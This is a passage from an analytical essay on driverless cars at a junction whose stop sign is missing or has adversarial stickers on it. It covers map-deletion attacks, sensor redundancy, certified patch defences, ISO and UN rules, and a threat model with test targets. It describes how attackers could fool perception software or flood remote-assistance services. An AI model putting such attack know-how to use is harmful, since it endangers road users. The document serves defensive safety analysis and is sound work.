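If the company deletes a sign from the map after enough cars have passed without detecting it, a sticker that hides the sign from cars for months will eventually get it deleted from the map as well. The company can add signs quickly, since a wrong addition mostly causes needless stops, but a person or the road authority should confirm every deletion.

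A car with neither a map entry nor a detection can still avoid a crash if it detects the cross traffic in time. Suppose the corner of a house stands c metres from the car's path and d metres from the path of the main-road traffic. If the car travels at speed v and a vehicle on the main road at speed u, and they would reach the crossing point together, the car first has a clear view of the other vehicle at a distance of

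d + c × v/u

from that point. With c and d both 6 metres, a car at 30 miles an hour gets its first view of a vehicle doing 45 from 10 metres away, and it needs 15 metres to stop. At 20 miles an hour, the view opens at 8.7 metres. The car then needs 6.7 metres for hard braking and another 1.2 while its tracker collects four detections, so it just manages to stop. With gentle braking, it would have to approach at about 15. The size of the vehicles would reduce these speeds further.

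Detecting cross traffic therefore helps at this junction only if the car has already slowed down, which requires it to recognize the junction as unclear. It can't treat every junction without a sign as unclear, because cars on a main road rightly pass many side streets without stopping. A map of the road layout helps even if it lacks the sign, since the car can slow wherever two roads cross and the map gives priority to neither. The back of an octagonal plate on the cross street is a useful clue that the other traffic has to stop. Slowing from 30 to 20 and speeding up again, at 2 metres per second squared, adds less than a second to the trip. The greater drawback is probably that a driver behind may not expect the car to slow.

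Adding sensors reduces the risk only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 per cent of crossing vehicles. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss one vehicle in 10,000. If fog, or an object shaped to fool both, makes them fail together in 0.2 per cent of cases, and their other misses are unrelated, both miss about one in 480. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of over 500 papers (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor among the field's overlooked problems.

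A safe stop is a fallback for a car that can no longer drive reliably. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which tracks drafts of UN rules on automated driving, records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition. The newer term is more accurate, because a car that stops in a 45-mile-an-hour lane avoids one risk but creates another. Something also has to trigger the fallback. Glare that blinds a camera can do so, but a clear image of a junction without a sign gives the car no reason to stop unless its map shows one there.

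Remote assistance has the same limitation, since a car that has missed a sign without registering a problem won't request help. A car that does request help travels 27 metres in two seconds at 30 miles an hour, so it has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives. Once it has stopped, a remote operator can easily read a sign under stickers. But attackers can also target the service itself. Shen and colleagues count forcing a car to fall back on human operators as an attack on availability, meaning the software's ability to deliver timely and reliable output. Someone who put up false signs at many junctions might cause a queue of requests like the one in the San Francisco power cut.

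### Defences built for patches

Some researchers have tried to make the perception software itself resist stickers. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. A covered patch has no effect, but the software doesn't know where the patch is, so it moves a mask across the picture and classifies one copy for each position. At least one mask has to cover the whole patch. For patches up to p pixels wide and masks placed s pixels apart, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as

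m = p + s − 1.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, masks placed 33 pixels apart must be 64 pixels wide to cover any patch up to 32 pixels wide. Six positions across and six down produce 36 masked copies.

If all the copies receive the same label, the software returns it. Otherwise, it adds a second mask, in every position in turn, to each copy whose label differs from the majority. If the first mask covers the whole patch, the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask goes, so the label should not change. The software returns a label that passes this test, or the majority label if none does.

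The guarantee applies to individual pictures. If the classifier labels an unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks, no single patch within the assumed size can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art among certified defences for classifiers that give each picture one label.

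The assumed patch size is a serious limit for road signs. If a 76-centimetre stop sign fills the picture, 32 pixels cover about 11 centimetres of it. A wider sticker may extend beyond every mask, but larger masks hide more of the sign. The RP2 team also used two rectangles, and a single mask covering both would hide much of the sign.

Masks can also cause errors on ordinary signs. Suppose one mask covers the 3 on an unaltered 35-mile-an-hour sign and the classifier reads the sign as 45. If it still reads 45 under every second mask, the software returns 45, because removing a patch would produce the same pattern of results. PatchCleanser trains the classifier on partly covered pictures to reduce such errors. Even a small loss of accuracy matters when attacks are rare. Take invented figures of 1 point lost on ordinary signs and 60 gained on attacked ones. By the method Gilmer and colleagues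 used, that defence is worth having only if more than 1.6 per cent of signs carry a patch. The defence also needs at least 36 classifications per picture, or 1,080 a second for one sign at 30 frames a second.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) adapts masking to defend object detectors against attacks that hide objects. It covers the frame on one side of a vertical or horizontal line, runs an ordinary detector on what remains, repeats this for both sides of many such lines, and merges the duplicate boxes. It doesn't need an estimate of the patch size, and it certifies individual objects instead of whole pictures. It works best when the patch is beside the object or near its edge. If a 20-centimetre sticker is in the middle of a stop sign 76 centimetres wide, a mask that covers the whole sticker leaves a strip of the sign at most 28 centimetres wide, and the detector has to recognize the sign from that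 strip.

Neither defence helps when a sign has fallen, because masks only remove information from the camera frame. ObjectSeeker also does not protect against the false sign on the main road, which remains visible in many of the masked frames. At this junction, a reliable map entry would help more than either defence, because it works for both the fallen sign and the stickered one.

### Safety rules and cybersecurity rules

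Vehicle standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. These include a car's inability to perceive its environment correctly and weaknesses in AI-based algorithms. The standard also covers the effects of weather, passive infrastructure and foreseeable misuse by other road users. A fallen stop sign is a hazard from passive infrastructure, whether wind or a thief brought it down. The evaluation includes maps that can affect safety and remote assistance that can lead to hazards, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

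For attacks that exploit weaknesses in a vehicle's security, ISO refers carmakers to ISO/SAE 21434, which covers the cybersecurity of electrical and electronic systems (ISO/SAE, 2021). The standard uses threat analysis and risk assessment, in which the carmaker lists what needs protection, describes how an attacker could damage it, rates the impact and feasibility, and decides how to treat the risk. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that the standard sets only high-level principles, so companies still have to choose a detailed method.

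UN Regulation 155 makes such an assessment a condition of approval in countries that apply it. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the regulation. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements closely match ISO 21434.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has a long list of threats that manufacturers must consider, but it does not include altered road signs. The two closest entries are interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The first could reasonably include a laser aimed at a lidar. The example for the second is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor, which involves tampering with the vehicle, whereas a sticker on a sign changes only what is in front of the camera.

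The regulation may still apply, because manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. A sticker designed to exploit a detector is arguably such a threat, since the detector runs on the car's electronics, although the attacker never connects to the car or touches it. Treating the sticker as a cyber threat seems the better reading, but it would be hard to call unbolting a sign a cyber threat, even if the person who did it wanted cars to crash.

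The classification matters because, if the sticker counts, the manufacturer must take proportionate measures, test them, and report at least once a year on its monitoring for attacks. The vehicle must also support forensic analysis of attempted attacks, which would help investigators distinguish a designed pattern from ordinary graffiti. An approval authority has less reason to object if the manufacturer leaves out stickers than if it leaves out a threat on the list. Carmakers should therefore assess the altered sign under both sets of rules, instead of letting each team assume the other has done it.

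*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes such a joint assessment, in which the safety and security teams start from the same description of the perception system. It also reviews two further standards. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. UL 4600, on autonomous vehicles, names adversarial weaknesses and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Under UL 4600, the company would have to justify any claim that its cars handle the missing sign at this junction. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks provides useful terms for describing what an attacker knows, but it imposes no duties on carmakers.

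The newest rules cover automated driving as a whole. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 covers vehicle approval, and a global technical regulation accompanies it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes their purpose as setting common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough. The draft of the global regulation also called for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and for monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

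A June 2026 proposal asked manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy or the use of different kinds of system (GlobalAutoRegs). But at a junction with a fallen sign, nothing in the car has failed, so a review that looks only at faults could miss this scenario. A document on interpreting the new rules was due before a UN working party in September 2026, and would be a good place to mention missing signs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA regards the regulations as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

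### A written threat model for the junction

A threat model for this junction has to include an estimate of how feasible an attack is. Pavlitska and colleagues rate a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as high in impact but medium in feasibility, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The rating doesn't cover whether the sticker would work on an unfamiliar detector, or whether the car would still brake in time.

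Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, use a more informative method in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They divide feasibility into reproducibility, which is whether someone can repeat an attack from its published description or code, and applicability, which is whether an attacker could carry it out in real conditions. Published stop-sign attacks have problems with both. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild two of them because they could not get the code, and most of the patterns had no effect on commercial cars.

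The model below gives the attacker the same knowledge as Wang and colleagues assumed in their tests of commercial cars. Its numbers are invented.

| Element | Entry for this junction |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person who wants a particular company's driverless taxis to run the stop sign |
| Knowledge | Public detectors and published studies, but not the taxi's software |
| Means | Stickers, paint or dirt on the sign; covering or removing it if those fail |
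| Constraints | Ten minutes at night; would prefer that human drivers still stop |
| Natural equivalents | A fallen or turned sign, a branch, snow, faded paint |
| System-level measures | Stop if the map or the camera reports a sign; approach at 15 mph if priority is unclear; confirm map deletions |
| Test | Complete approaches with the sign intact, missing, partly hidden and stickered, with and without its map entry |
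| Acceptable result | The taxi runs a missing or hidden sign in no more than 0.06% of approaches, and a stickered sign no more often |

The limit of 0.06 per cent comes from a target of one injury crash per century at this junction. If 50 taxis pass each day and the sign is missing or hidden for three days a year, that makes 150 dangerous approaches a year. At 0.11 crashes for each sign run, the figure used earlier for a dangerous intersection, the taxis can run the sign on at most 0.01/(150 × 0.11), or 0.06 per cent, of those approaches. If the map lacks one sign in 200 across many such junctions, the taxis would have to prevent about 88 per cent of the remaining violations by slowing down and watching the cross traffic.

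Showing that the rate is this low takes many tests. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/q, so the company needs roughly 5,000 runs without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.06 per cent. At the same confidence, the 150 clean runs in the 2023 stop-sign simulation show only that the rate is below 2 per cent. Most of the 5,000 runs would have to be simulated, with a smaller number on a track to check the simulation. The weather, light and cross traffic also have to vary, because repeating the same sunny approach adds almost no evidence.

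The missing-sign test also covers stickers that only hide the sign. It doesn't cover stickers that produce a false label, or cases where occasional detections make the planner alternate between stopping and driving on. To test those cases, the company should give a separate team a copy of the detector and a fixed amount of time to find a pattern that makes the car run the sign.

The false stop sign on the main road needs a separate test, since a car that always obeys signs would pass every test on the side street. On the main road, the taxi might pass if it brakes gently, stops short of the junction, moves on when the way is clear, and reports the sign for checking. A metal stop sign on a proper post may fool human drivers too, so nobody can reasonably require the taxi to ignore it.
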